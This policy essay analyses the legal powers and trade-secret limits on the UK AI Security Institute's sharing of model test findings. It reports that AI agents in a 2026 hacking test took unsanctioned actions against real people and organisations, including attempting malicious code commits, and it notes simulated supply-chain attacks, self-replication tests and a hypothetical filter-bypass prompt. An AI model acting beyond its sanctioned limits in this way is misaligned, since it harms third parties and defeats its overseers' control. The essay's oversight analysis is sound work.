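# Sharing an AI safety institute's risk findings with regulators, downstream developers and the public: legal powers and trade-secret limits

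## The 2024 proposal and the terms it depends on

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for risks. Britain set up the first, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. AISI describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is part of a ministry and has no founding statute of its own. Its staff examine models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, often before release, and gain risk information, which means knowledge of a model's dangerous abilities, failures, safeguards and any incidents.

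Regulators, downstream developers and the public could also use the institute's findings. A sector regulator, a public authority that oversees one field such as finance or medicines, may be supervising banks or hospitals that rely on the model. A downstream developer, a firm that builds its own product on another company's model, inherits any faults in that model, and the public is affected by the results. The law partly determines what the institute may tell each of them, and Parliament wrote most of the relevant law without AI in mind.

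### The proposal

In the summer of 2024 Britain's new Labour government was drafting an AI bill. According to press reports, the bill would make AI companies' voluntary safety promises binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. That September a group of researchers and policy staff tried to influence the bill with a joint position paper, the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024). Most of the paper deals with money for regulators, the scope of the bill and alignment with other countries, but one short passage recommends giving the institute a mandate to share what it knows with the public and with sector regulators, where that is relevant to them. The mandate should set out its purposes clearly and provide for "appropriate levels of transparency that respect trade secrets".

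The 2024 proposal describes two expected benefits of sharing the findings. Downstream developers and the public could spot the risks of particular models, and sector regulators would have evidence when they tried to hold developers to account for breaking their safety commitments. These commitments were promises about testing, risk limits and disclosure that companies had made earlier that year.

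Both benefits depend on details that the passage leaves open. It names regulators and the public as recipients but not downstream developers, who would presumably learn of a risk at the same time as the public. That works for a finding anyone may read, but not for one that a bank's engineers need in detail and a criminal should never see. Each regulator also enforces its own statute. A medicines regulator can act against an unsafe medical device, but it has no obvious power to punish a company for breaking a promise made at a summit. Evidence of a broken promise helps it only if the conduct also breaks a rule in its own field, or if Parliament has made the promise binding. The Tony Blair Institute paper itself says that many regulators lack the money, powers and technical expertise to deal with AI.

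The wider design relies heavily on the sharing mandate. The institute would become an independent technical body that monitors whether developers comply with binding rules and reports publicly on what it finds, but never enforces the rules itself. Its only leverage would be the information it gives to those who can punish companies. Existing regulators would do most of the enforcing, perhaps joined later by a new one, and in the meantime ministers could impose penalties based on the institute's evidence. The stated reason for keeping enforcement separate is that companies trust a technical body more than a regulator and so cooperate with it more readily, though others dispute this. A company deciding whether to hand over an unreleased model may not care much whether the institute fines it or passes the evidence to somebody who will.

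The six co-authors came from the Tony Blair Institute and the universities of Oxford and Cambridge. Nine other people contributed, four of whom worked for AI or technology companies: Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, Owen Larter of Microsoft, Rebecca Stimson of Meta and Max Fenkell of Scale AI. According to the editor's notes, neither co-authorship nor contribution implies agreement with every point. The paper is therefore not evidence that Anthropic, Microsoft or Meta accepted the sharing mandate, but it does show that people from companies that could lose from the mandate took part in the consultation.

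### What a test can reveal

The institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), sets out four areas for testing. Testers look for abilities that would help someone misuse a model, for instance to break into computers or acquire a weapon; harms to society, such as manipulation and bias; weaknesses in safeguards; and abilities that could lead to loss of control of the model, such as deceiving human operators or copying itself. Ministers also promised in the document that the institute would share its findings with regulators, companies and the public as appropriate, through voluntary channels. The 2024 proposal would add a legal basis for this sharing.

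Some of the results are public. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute's published work on the OpenAI model covered narrow hacking tasks, simulated attacks on whole networks, and the model's safeguards. The hacking tasks came from a suite of 95 at four levels of difficulty. For the simulated attacks, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are networks of computers with planted weaknesses where an attacker must complete each stage to reach the next. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these ranges from start to finish.

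A test can also reveal behaviour that nobody set out to measure. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine hacking test. The AI agents under test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The testers had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters, as they do to see what a model is capable of. Anyone who receives such a finding needs to know about those conditions, because a downstream developer whose customers use the model with every filter on faces a different risk.

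Suppose the institute tests a new model and writes a ten-page report. Page two records that the model broke into a simulated company network in six attempts out of ten. Page five explains how the developer's misuse filter works and which signals trigger it, details the developer shared so that testers could attack the filter properly. Page eight quotes a prompt that gets past the filter.

A bank that runs its customer service on this model needs page two, which reports that there is a way past the filter. It doesn't need the wording of the attack on page eight or the engineering details on page five, which would be valuable to a rival AI company. The developer should get page eight the same day, and almost nobody else should have it until the filter is fixed. Publishing the whole report would reveal the developer's engineering and a working attack, but withholding all of it would leave the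 bank unaware of the problem. Page eight may become harmless in the week the developer repairs the filter, while page five could stay valuable for years.

"Respect for trade secrets" applies only to page five. The prompt on page eight is the institute's own discovery, and it is dangerous regardless of its commercial value. If "appropriate levels of transparency" is meant to cover the prompt, a statute would have to make that explicit.

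### Trade secrets and other business confidences

The legal meaning of "trade secret" is narrower than the everyday one. The WTO, the World Trade Organization, administers a treaty on intellectual property called TRIPS, and Article 39 of that treaty gives the pattern. Information has to meet three conditions:

1. It is secret, in the sense that people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it.
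2. It has commercial value because it is secret.
3. The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* and Britain's Trade Secrets (Enforcement, etc.) Regulations 2018 repeat these conditions almost word for word.

The workings of the filter on page five would probably qualify as a trade secret, provided that the developer has guarded them. The test score on page two is less likely to qualify. A developer could argue that keeping a bad score secret has commercial value because customers would leave if they saw it, but that is a very broad reading of the second condition. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees Britain's freedom of information law, cites a tribunal that took the term "trade secret" to suggest "something technical, unique and achieved with a degree of difficulty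 and investment". A score on a test set by someone else does not seem to fit that description.

The law can permit disclosure of even a real trade secret. TRIPS requires governments that demand test data before approving new medicines or farm chemicals to protect the data against disclosure, "except where necessary to protect the public" or where other steps prevent unfair commercial use. The European Union directive leaves in place any law that requires or allows public authorities to disclose business information they hold. In Britain, the 2018 regulations make disclosing a trade secret unlawful where it is a breach of confidence, but Parliament can provide by statute that a given disclosure breaches no confidence. These texts leave a good deal of discretion, so how far the institute should "respect" trade secrets is largely a policy choice.

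Commercially confidential information is a wider category than trade secrets. It covers any business information whose release could harm the firm it concerns, whether or not it meets the three conditions for a trade secret. The Freedom of Information Act 2000, which gives the public a right to ask for official documents, treats the two separately. One subsection of section 43 exempts trade secrets, and another exempts information whose release would be likely to prejudice someone's commercial interests. If either exemption covers the page-two score, it is the second.

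The difference matters because it changes what an authority must prove. According to the ICO, an authority need not show that releasing a trade secret would do harm. For other commercial information, it must show how releasing the particular item would cause harm, and the risk must be real and significant. In a 2018 case about the sale of Teesside airport, a tribunal rejected a council's claim because neither the council nor the company could show that link. In either case, the authority must then weigh the public interest in release. It should nearly always ask the company for its views, but the decision is the authority's. A tribunal once disregarded a council's arguments about harm to Ryanair because the council had never asked Ryanair. These rules govern requests from the public, not what the institute might volunteer to a regulator, but they show that officials can test a claim of commercial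 harm.

### Gateways, powers and duties

A British public body needs a legal power for anything it does, including sharing information. *Data Sharing between Public Bodies* (2014), a study by the Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, explains that departments headed by a minister have some powers under common law (judge-made law) as well as those in statutes. It adds that a body created by an Act of Parliament has only the powers that legislation gives it, expressly or by implication. The institute is now part of a ministerial department. If Parliament made it independent, as the 2024 proposal recommends, it would lose the common-law powers, and a sharing mandate that is now useful would become almost indispensable.

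Lawyers call this kind of statutory provision an information gateway. It allows a public body to disclose, to named recipients or for named purposes, information that it would otherwise have to keep confidential. A gateway can also limit the type and amount of information disclosed, forbid the recipient to pass it on, and make misuse a crime. Some gateways contain a use restriction, which limits what the recipient may do with the information, for example by barring its use for enforcement.

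*The information gateway* (2026), from the government's Office for Digital Identities and Attributes, describes section 45 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets public authorities give information about a person to firms that check identities online. The firm must be on an official register, the purpose must be to verify identity or eligibility, and the person concerned must have asked. Authorities do not have to share, but they should have a reasonable justification for refusing and explain it to the firm. They must have regard to a code of practice, and the power does not start until both Houses of Parliament have approved that code.

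Most gateways likewise create a power to disclose, not a duty, and bodies often leave it unused. Police, fire services and councils told the Law Commission that other bodies were free to share information with them but chose not to. The holder bears the cost and legal risk of sharing, while the recipient gets the benefit but cannot compel disclosure. Broad powers helped little, because cautious officials feared that a court would later read unstated limits into them. Strict conditions sometimes led to more sharing. The tax authority said that criminal penalties for leaks gave it the confidence to release material it would otherwise have kept. But narrow drafting can exclude bodies that need the information. Regulations made in 2010 let Ofsted, the inspectorate for children's services, disclose parts of its register of children's homes only to the local authority where a home stood. The police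 needed the register to protect children but could not get it until ministers amended the regulations in 2013.

This evidence comes from 87 written responses and some 50 meetings, many of them with officials who had wanted data and not received it, and it concerns personal data more than company secrets. The incentive problem probably applies to the institute too, and may be worse there. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that the institute has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill, while Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that two of the most important developers might stop providing them. This gives the institute a strong reason not to use a discretionary power to share findings just when a finding would embarrass a company. A duty to share would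 remove that temptation and let the institute tell the company that it had no choice. But a duty could also make companies hand over less in the first place, and a badly drafted one might force the institute to disclose details like the prompt on page eight.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed up to the safety commitments behind that year's proposal. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai among the signatories. In the same document, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments but added that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

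*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived online by AGORA, commits companies to assess the risks of their most advanced models throughout a model's life, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds. In the extreme, if they cannot keep risks below the thresholds, they will not develop or deploy the model. They also promise to keep improving their methods, to assign responsibility and resources inside the company, and to explain what part outsiders such as governments and academics play in assessing risks. Each company was to publish a safety framework along these lines before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

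Each company sets its own thresholds, so a test result alone rarely proves a breach. A model's ability to break into a simulated network, for example, is evidence of a breach only if the developer's framework treats that ability as intolerable or requires safeguards that are missing. A regulator would need to compare the institute's finding with the company's framework.

In Paragraph VII, the companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out their other promises, except insofar as this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still give the more detailed information to "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* took the exceptions to mean that companies need not provide any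 information in such cases. The word "insofar" suggests a narrower reading, in which a company may withhold the harmful part but must publish the rest.

Even on that reading, the exceptions are broad. "Sensitive commercial information" covers far more than trade secrets, and the text leaves only the company to weigh it against the benefit to society. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. None of the sixteen was based in Britain, so the British institute can claim the fuller information only as some other trusted actor. The paragraph also has no rule on what a trusted actor may pass on, which is where the 2024 proposal begins.

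Any law that lets a public body share what it has learned about a company has to settle four questions: why it may share the information, with whom, in how much detail, and who decides what is secret. The purpose could be to warn users, to help a regulator enforce a rule, or to let the public judge a company's promises. The level of detail also matters, because a single test result can be released as a one-line warning, as a named model's score, or as part of an industry-wide trend of the kind in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The 2024 proposal at least outlines answers to the first three questions, but it doesn't specify who decides what is secret. If the company decides, a promise to respect trade secrets could override the rest of the mandate.

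## What the UK institute shares under voluntary agreements

For three years, AISI has tested models and shared its findings without a statute of its own. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). AI companies give it access to their models by agreement, and officials decide case by case who else should see the results. In that time, AISI has stayed silent during a public dispute it could have helped settle, and a foreign government has asked two of the main companies that supply it with models to hold back their new ones.

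### Access by agreement

Before AISI existed, leading AI companies had pledged to give "priority access" to the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government team from which AISI grew. In AISI's founding document, the UK government wrote only that it would "seek" the same access for AISI, so that staff could test without hindrance and share the results as appropriate. It also wrote that AISI could act as a "trusted intermediary" between AI companies, because competition law and intellectual property concerns limit what they can tell each other. For instance, if testers find a trick that defeats one company's filter, a rival with a similar filter would want to know. But this role also gives companies a reason for caution, because AISI holds their secrets and is in regular contact with their competitors.

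The UK's December 2025 agreement with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gives an idea of the usual terms. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) provides for priority technical access to the company's most advanced models and an exchange of technical information with AISI. In the notes to its press release, DSIT (2025) called the memorandum "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements". Google DeepMind could therefore end the access without breaching a contract. The last phrase quoted leaves room for separate binding agreements, most obviously on confidentiality. If such terms exist, AISI could lose access to a model and still have to keep what it had already seen confidential.

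A companion agreement covers research. AISI expects it to bring shared access to data and ideas, and joint publications, starting with studies of AI's economic effects and of ways to monitor a model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind gave a similar account in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025). (Owen Larter had contributed to the 2024 proposal while at Microsoft.) Joint papers may be good research, but they are a poor substitute for independent reports on a company's models, because a company that co-writes a paper has a say in what goes into it.

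The government also wants to work with Google DeepMind on scientific research. Fortune (2025) described plans for a robotic laboratory, built around Google's Gemini models, that would make and study hundreds of materials a day, and for joint work on nuclear fusion. Ministers who hope for such projects have a reason to avoid a public quarrel with the company, and AISI's staff answer to those ministers. Making AISI independent of the department, as the 2024 proposal recommends, would reduce that pressure but not AISI's own need for access.

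### The publication policy

In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024), AISI says it aims to release "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on information that is proprietary, sensitive or related to national security. It keeps the details of its methods confidential because a developer who knew the questions could prepare a model for them.

These restrictions are much wider than "respect for trade secrets". A company could call almost anything it owns proprietary, and AISI did not define "sensitive". The policy also doesn't require anyone to show that publication would cause harm, as an authority must when it uses the commercial-interests exemption in freedom of information law. AISI is part of DSIT, a government department, so anyone can request a test result under that law, and officials would have to justify a refusal. But the person asking has to know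 or guess that the result exists.

In the same document, AISI says it gives developers feedback "without any representations or warranties as to its accuracy", describes its tests as preliminary, and declines to label any system safe. These caveats are reasonable for a young science, but they create a problem for regulators. If a regulator used one of these findings to penalise a company, the company would ask how AISI ran the test and whether another laboratory could repeat it. AISI would then have to choose between revealing its methods and weakening the regulator's case. A sharing mandate that protected only the developer's secrets would not solve this problem, because the methods are AISI's secret.

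### Who hears of a finding, and when

AISI normally tells the developer first, since only the developer can repair the model. In October 2024 AISI gave the example of a company that strengthens its safeguards after testers report specific attacks. In the imaginary ten-page report, AISI would send the developer the working prompt on page eight at this stage. This raises no legal difficulty, because AISI is telling a company about its own product.

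According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI draws on its findings in its daily dealings with AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts. It works closely with the defence science agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, which leads Britain's defence against computer attacks. In April 2024, AISI and its American counterpart agreed to test models jointly and to share research and model access. They have since published joint tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot. AISI's May 2026 agreement with its Australian counterpart includes sharing research findings.

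The factsheet does not list sector regulators among the recipients, although ministers had promised in 2023 that AISI would share findings with them. It mentions regulators only as bodies that can respond flexibly to new capabilities, and does not explain how they would learn of them. AISI may well brief some regulators privately, but neither the founding document nor the later policy and factsheet describes a regular channel like the ones for security agencies and foreign partners. Without a private briefing, a financial regulator learns of a finding when the public does. So does a bank that has built its customer service on the model, unless the developer chooses to warn it.

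The public is the last to receive AISI's findings and often gets few details. AISI's blog carried reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 a month later. For the next eleven months, no title or summary on the blog named an advanced model that AISI had tested. The next to do so was a post on 26 November 2025 about tests of three Claude models for misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against the developer's intentions. AISI remained active during the gap, and by the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 advanced systems. Some results may have appeared in other posts or in the developers' own documents, but a regulator or customer following AISI's headlines would have learned almost nothing about any particular product.

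### Reports on a named model

In 2026 AISI named models much more often. Besides its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it published tests of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people build into their own products.

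A downstream developer can act on a report like this the same day. A firm planning to move from an older OpenAI model to Astra could postpone the change or stop the model from altering shared code without a person's approval. A regulator could ask the firms it supervises whether they use Astra and what controls they have. The report is less useful for showing that OpenAI broke a promise, because a regulator would still have to compare the behaviour with OpenAI's own framework. Tests of safeguards are more useful for this, because they may show that a particular safeguard the company promised does not work.

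AISI can also name models whose developers have given it no access. In 2026 it reported that two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The developers of both had released them for anyone to download, so AISI could publish without needing permission or risking a relationship. It is therefore freer to criticise models that others can also test than unreleased ones, which it may be the only outside body to know about.

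### The Trends Report

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 avoids this constraint by pooling results from two years of AISI tests, covering models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI wrote that it did not intend to compare specific models or developers, and it withheld the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

In the pooled results, models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time on average, up from just over a tenth of the time in early 2024. Success on tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself to other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. In one experiment, people without scientific training tried to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a workable one were 4.7 times as high for those who used AI as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

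Regulators can use figures like these to plan, although the figures don't show which companies to contact. AISI found that people increasingly entrust AI agents with high-stakes tasks such as transferring assets, which would help a financial regulator decide where to send its inspectors. It also found that over a third of British citizens had used AI for emotional support or social contact, which could help a health regulator make the same decision.

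The missing model names are a more serious loss for downstream developers. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as the other's, at least for some kinds of malicious request. A bank choosing a supplier would want to know which models these were. AISI also found weaknesses in every system it tested, which gives the bank a reason not to rely on the developer's filter alone but doesn't help it choose between suppliers.

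A model's name is very unlikely to be a trade secret in this context. The company with the weaker safeguards could still argue that the information is commercially confidential, because the comparison would embarrass it and might drive away customers. It could also argue that naming the model would direct attackers to it. The security argument is stronger, but it no longer applies once the company has fixed the weakness or withdrawn the model. AISI currently has no published rule on when, if ever, it will name the models. A mandate could let it give the names to regulators at once and to the public after a set time.

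### The 2026 incident report

In the summer of 2026, AISI had to report on an incident in which its own staff had made mistakes. It had run one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI reported that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs, and staff counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

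| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The nine runs in 43 do not give a failure rate for Mythos 5. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. In some runs the testers had also set up the task wrongly, which led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Internet access was on and the developers' misuse filters were off, a combination that AISI says customers do not get.

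AISI staff discovered the activity on 28 July and, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the report came out on 4 August. In that week, AISI told GitHub, the website where much of the activity had taken place, worked with it to notify affected users, and contacted other affected parties. Its public summary doesn't mention notifying any sector regulator. AISI also planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. On 23 October AISI (2026) published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, and Anthropic released its own the same day, repeating the figure of nine runs in 43. A regulator could therefore start from agreed facts, which is unusual when a company's product has misbehaved.

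The incident report is AISI's most open publication about a failure. Openness was probably easier in this case because strangers had seen the agents' activity on a public website, so AISI could hardly have kept it secret. The facts also revealed little that a developer could claim as its own engineering. A downstream developer that lets agents built on Mythos 5 use the internet could respond by restricting their access and monitoring them as they work, and a regulator could ask firms about such agents. The report would be harder to use as evidence of a broken safety commitment, because Anthropic had not publicly released the model in the form that AISI tested.

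### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, on 25 March 2025 and labelled it experimental. It did not publish the model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, until mid-April. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They objected that the public could use the model for weeks before Google published an account of its safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including AISI, had examined its models.

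The timing of AISI's testing also mattered, because a test before release can lead a company to delay or add safeguards, while a later test can at best lead it to fix a product people are already using. AISI knew when Google gave it access and whether it received the version the public was using or an earlier one, and those two facts alone would have been enough to assess Google's reply. It also knew what its testers had found, whether they had told Google, and whether they had asked for more time.

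AISI could have published those two facts in one sentence. Neither is likely to be a trade secret under the three conditions in the TRIPS treaty. Before a launch, a company can reasonably object to publishing the date on which it shared a model, because rivals would learn that a product was coming, but that reason no longer applies after the launch. Yet the dispute fell in the middle of the eleven months in which AISI's blog headlines named no tested model. Up to the end of October 2026, no title or summary on the blog had named a Gemini model. The parliamentarians had to argue from the timing of Google's documents, although a government department answerable to Parliament held better evidence.

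AISI's dates would have settled the factual dispute but would not have proved a breach. The Seoul commitments call for transparency, but they don't require a model card on the day of release or a government test of every model. If Google had given AISI the model only after 25 March, its reply would have looked weak, but it could still have argued that it had complied with the commitments as written. To enforce them, a regulator would have needed both AISI's dates and a more precise commitment to compare them with.

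### The White House request of September 2026

Until September 2026, Anthropic had always included AISI in the tests it arranged before releasing a model. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported the first exception on 9 September. Anthropic announced that the new model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the American government to widen access. This was consistent with Constantin (2026), *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, which in July had described the administration as already dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

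On 22 September the two companies launched more models, and two days later the news site Politico reported that the White House had asked both to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. The stated aim was to ensure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico, "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier practice, unless the policy was new or the American government had previously finished its own checks in time. A British official confirmed the report the next day, and both companies declined to comment.

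On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request. According to The Straits Times' account of that report, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give AISI early access without defying their government. The two press reports were seventeen days apart. By 11 October, AISI had waited at least a month for Mythos 5.1, and permission to share a model does not mean that testers had received it. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that Britain was preparing to push for tougher AI security and international regulation.

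The gap is poor evidence that companies punish openness, even though the news that AISI had not received Mythos 5's successor came five weeks after the incident report of 4 August, in which AISI publicly tied Mythos 5 to attacks on real people. The American request is enough to explain the gap, and OpenAI received the same request. Anthropic also went on to publish its own analysis alongside AISI's in October.

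AISI kept publishing during the gap, and its report on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks appeared four days after Politico's story. AISI can produce findings for months from a model it already has, so a short interruption mainly harms its work on the newest models, whose risks nobody outside the company and the American government knows.

### What a disclosure power could have changed

A power to share findings would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1. The sharing mandate in the 2024 proposal covers information AISI already holds, and in September 2026 AISI did not have the information. A separate power to compel access might have helped, but probably less than it seems. Some later proposals for new powers would make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 there. Even with a model on sale in Britain, an American company would have faced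 a British order and a conflicting request from its own government.

Britain's arrangement therefore depends on the goodwill of both the companies and the White House, but ministers had planned only for the companies. The companies' pledges had no legal force. As far as the press reports show, the White House request had none either, but the administration had more ways to penalise a refusal. According to The Straits Times, President Trump's AI task force said two days before the reversal became public that developers must report security incidents with their models. The UK could still only request information of this kind.

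Companies have also voluntarily given AISI a depth of access that might be hard to require by law. As a trusted partner, AISI can switch off a company's misuse filters. A company under a legal order could supply the model but do no more than the order required, while its engineers answered questions slowly and its lawyers argued over each request. Cyber-threat sharing offers better evidence on the separate question of whether wider sharing would make companies less open.

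A disclosure duty could have made a smaller difference if it had required AISI to keep a public register of the advanced models on sale in Britain, with an entry added soon after each launch. Each entry would state whether AISI had tested the model, when it received access, which version it saw and whether the filters were on. It would include no scores, prompts or engineering details. In 2025 the parliamentarians could have used the register to check whether AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro before 25 March. In September 2026 a bank about to adopt one of the models launched on the 22nd could have checked whether AISI had tested it, instead of relying on a leak to Politico.

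Companies would have little ground to call such an entry a trade secret once the model was on sale. Some might still object that "not tested" looks like a criticism of them when the cause is AISI's limited staff or a foreign government. The register could give the reason, but saying that the US government had blocked access would be a diplomatic matter, and ministers might want a national security exception for it. If they could use that exception without having to justify it to anyone, they would probably apply it to the most important entries.

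## The Enterprise Act 2002: a British law that permits disclosure by purpose

Part 9 of the *Enterprise Act 2002* sets out when British consumer and competition authorities may disclose information they obtain about companies through their work. The main authority is the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which replaced the Office of Fair Trading (OFT) in 2014. The law also binds local trading standards officers, who check such things as weights and safety labels. Like AISI, these bodies hold companies' secrets mixed with facts that customers and other regulators could use. Part 9 first bans them from disclosing any of this information, then lists the purposes for which they may disclose it.

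### The general ban

Section 237 forbids disclosing "specified information" about a person's affairs during their lifetime, or about a company's business while that business exists. The ban applies whether or not the information is valuable or harmful, so a company's delivery times start with the same protection as its secret recipe. It doesn't cover information that has already lawfully reached the public.

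Information is "specified" if it comes to an authority in connection with its functions under particular laws. Section 238 of the *Enterprise Act 2002* names several parts of the Act, and Schedule 14 lists the other laws. Ministers can extend that list by order. According to the government's notes on the Act, Part 9 does not restrict information that falls outside this definition. AISI has no statutory functions, so its findings are not currently "specified" information.

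A new AI statute could bring them in with a single line. Parliament did this in 2024, when it gave the CMA power to demand information from petrol retailers. According to the government's notes on the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, adding the new powers to Schedule 14 placed everything the CMA learned through them under the ban. For an AI institute, the phrase "comes to" would be ambiguous. A developer's description of its misuse filter clearly comes to the institute, but the institute's own staff produce test scores. The statute would need to specify whether the ban covers both.

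### The gateways

Consent is the simplest gateway (section 239). The authority needs the consent of whoever supplied the information, if it knows who that was, and of the business or individual the information is about. If this were the only gateway, a company could block the disclosure of information it wanted to hide.

Most disclosures that matter here would rely on section 241. It allows an authority to disclose information to anyone, including the public, to help the authority carry out its own statutory functions. If the authority discloses the information privately, the recipient may not use it for any other purpose, or pass it on without the authority's agreement. The authority may also disclose information to help somebody else carry out functions under the laws listed in Schedule 15. That recipient may use it only for purposes related to such functions.

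An authority therefore has to identify a function that Parliament has given it or the recipient. If an AI statute copied section 241 but described the institute's function only as testing advanced models, a public warning would be hard to justify, because warning people does not help anyone test a model. The statute would have to make warning users a separate function.

The safety commitments that companies made at Seoul raise the same difficulty. No British regulator has a statutory function of enforcing them, so a gateway modelled on the second half of section 241 would not let the institute send a regulator evidence merely because a company had broken a commitment. The institute could publish the evidence only if its own functions included monitoring the commitments.

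Downstream developers would come under the first half of the section. The institute could tell a lender in confidence that a model was unreliable, to protect the lender's customers. The lender would break the law if it then used the finding to negotiate a lower price from the developer.

Section 241A also allows disclosure for civil lawsuits, but only if ministers have specified both the kind of information and the kind of lawsuit, and never for information from merger, market or competition investigations. Section 242 is broader and lets an authority give information to anyone in connection with investigating or prosecuting any crime in the United Kingdom, if the disclosure is proportionate.

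The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* replaced the single gateway for disclosing information to foreign authorities with three. A British authority may now disclose information to help both itself and a foreign authority, to help the foreign authority alone, or under a cooperation agreement that a minister has approved. Better Regulation's *Overseas disclosures for both overseas and domestic purposes* (2025) dates the first of these from 1 January 2025. Under the first two, the foreign authority generally needs British consent before it uses the information for another purpose or passes it on. That restriction does not apply if the foreign authority's own law requires it to release the information, which may concern developers worried about their secrets going abroad.

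These gateways would suit AISI badly because they cover foreign bodies that investigate or prosecute breaches of the law, whereas AISI's American and Australian counterparts test models. If Parliament copied the gateways unchanged, some of AISI's existing joint work could become unlawful, unless AISI could justify it under section 241 as helping it carry out its own functions.

Like most British gateways, those in Part 9 create powers to disclose, not duties.

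### Three considerations and a criminal offence

Even when a gateway is open, the authority must think about what to leave out. Section 244 of the *Enterprise Act 2002* lists three considerations:

1. The need to exclude sensitive information, so far as practicable.
2. The need to exclude commercial information and private information, so far as practicable.
3. How far disclosing the commercial or private information is necessary for the purpose of the disclosure.

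The definitions in section 246A of the *Enterprise Act 2002* have been fully in force since January 2025. Sensitive information is anything whose disclosure the authority thinks would be contrary to the public interest. Commercial information is information about a business whose disclosure the authority thinks might significantly harm its "legitimate business interests". Private information is the equivalent for individuals. Section 244 previously contained the same tests, so the amendment mainly reorganised the text rather than changing the law. The third consideration still refers to two paragraphs that the amendment removed, but its meaning is clear enough.

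The 2024 proposal left open who decides what is secret. Under Part 9, the authority decides, because the definitions depend on what the authority "thinks". A company can argue its case and ask a court to review an unreasonable decision, but it has no veto. The word "legitimate" also lets the authority reject a weak claim. A company has an interest in customers not learning that its product is faulty, but an official could reasonably doubt that this interest is legitimate. And since the authority need only "have regard" to the considerations, it may release even a trade secret if the purpose requires it.

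Section 245 makes it a crime to disclose information in breach of the ban or to use it for a purpose that Part 9 does not permit. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. The offence covers recipients who misuse information as well as officials who leak it, which ought to reassure companies.

Criminal penalties may also make officials too cautious. The tax authority told the Law Commission that such penalties gave it the confidence to release more, but the ICO has treated them as a reason to withhold its own records. The ICO works under a different secrecy law, which allows disclosure when the public interest makes it necessary. In refusing one request, it found no compelling public interest and noted that its staff "risk criminal liability if they disclose information without lawful authority".

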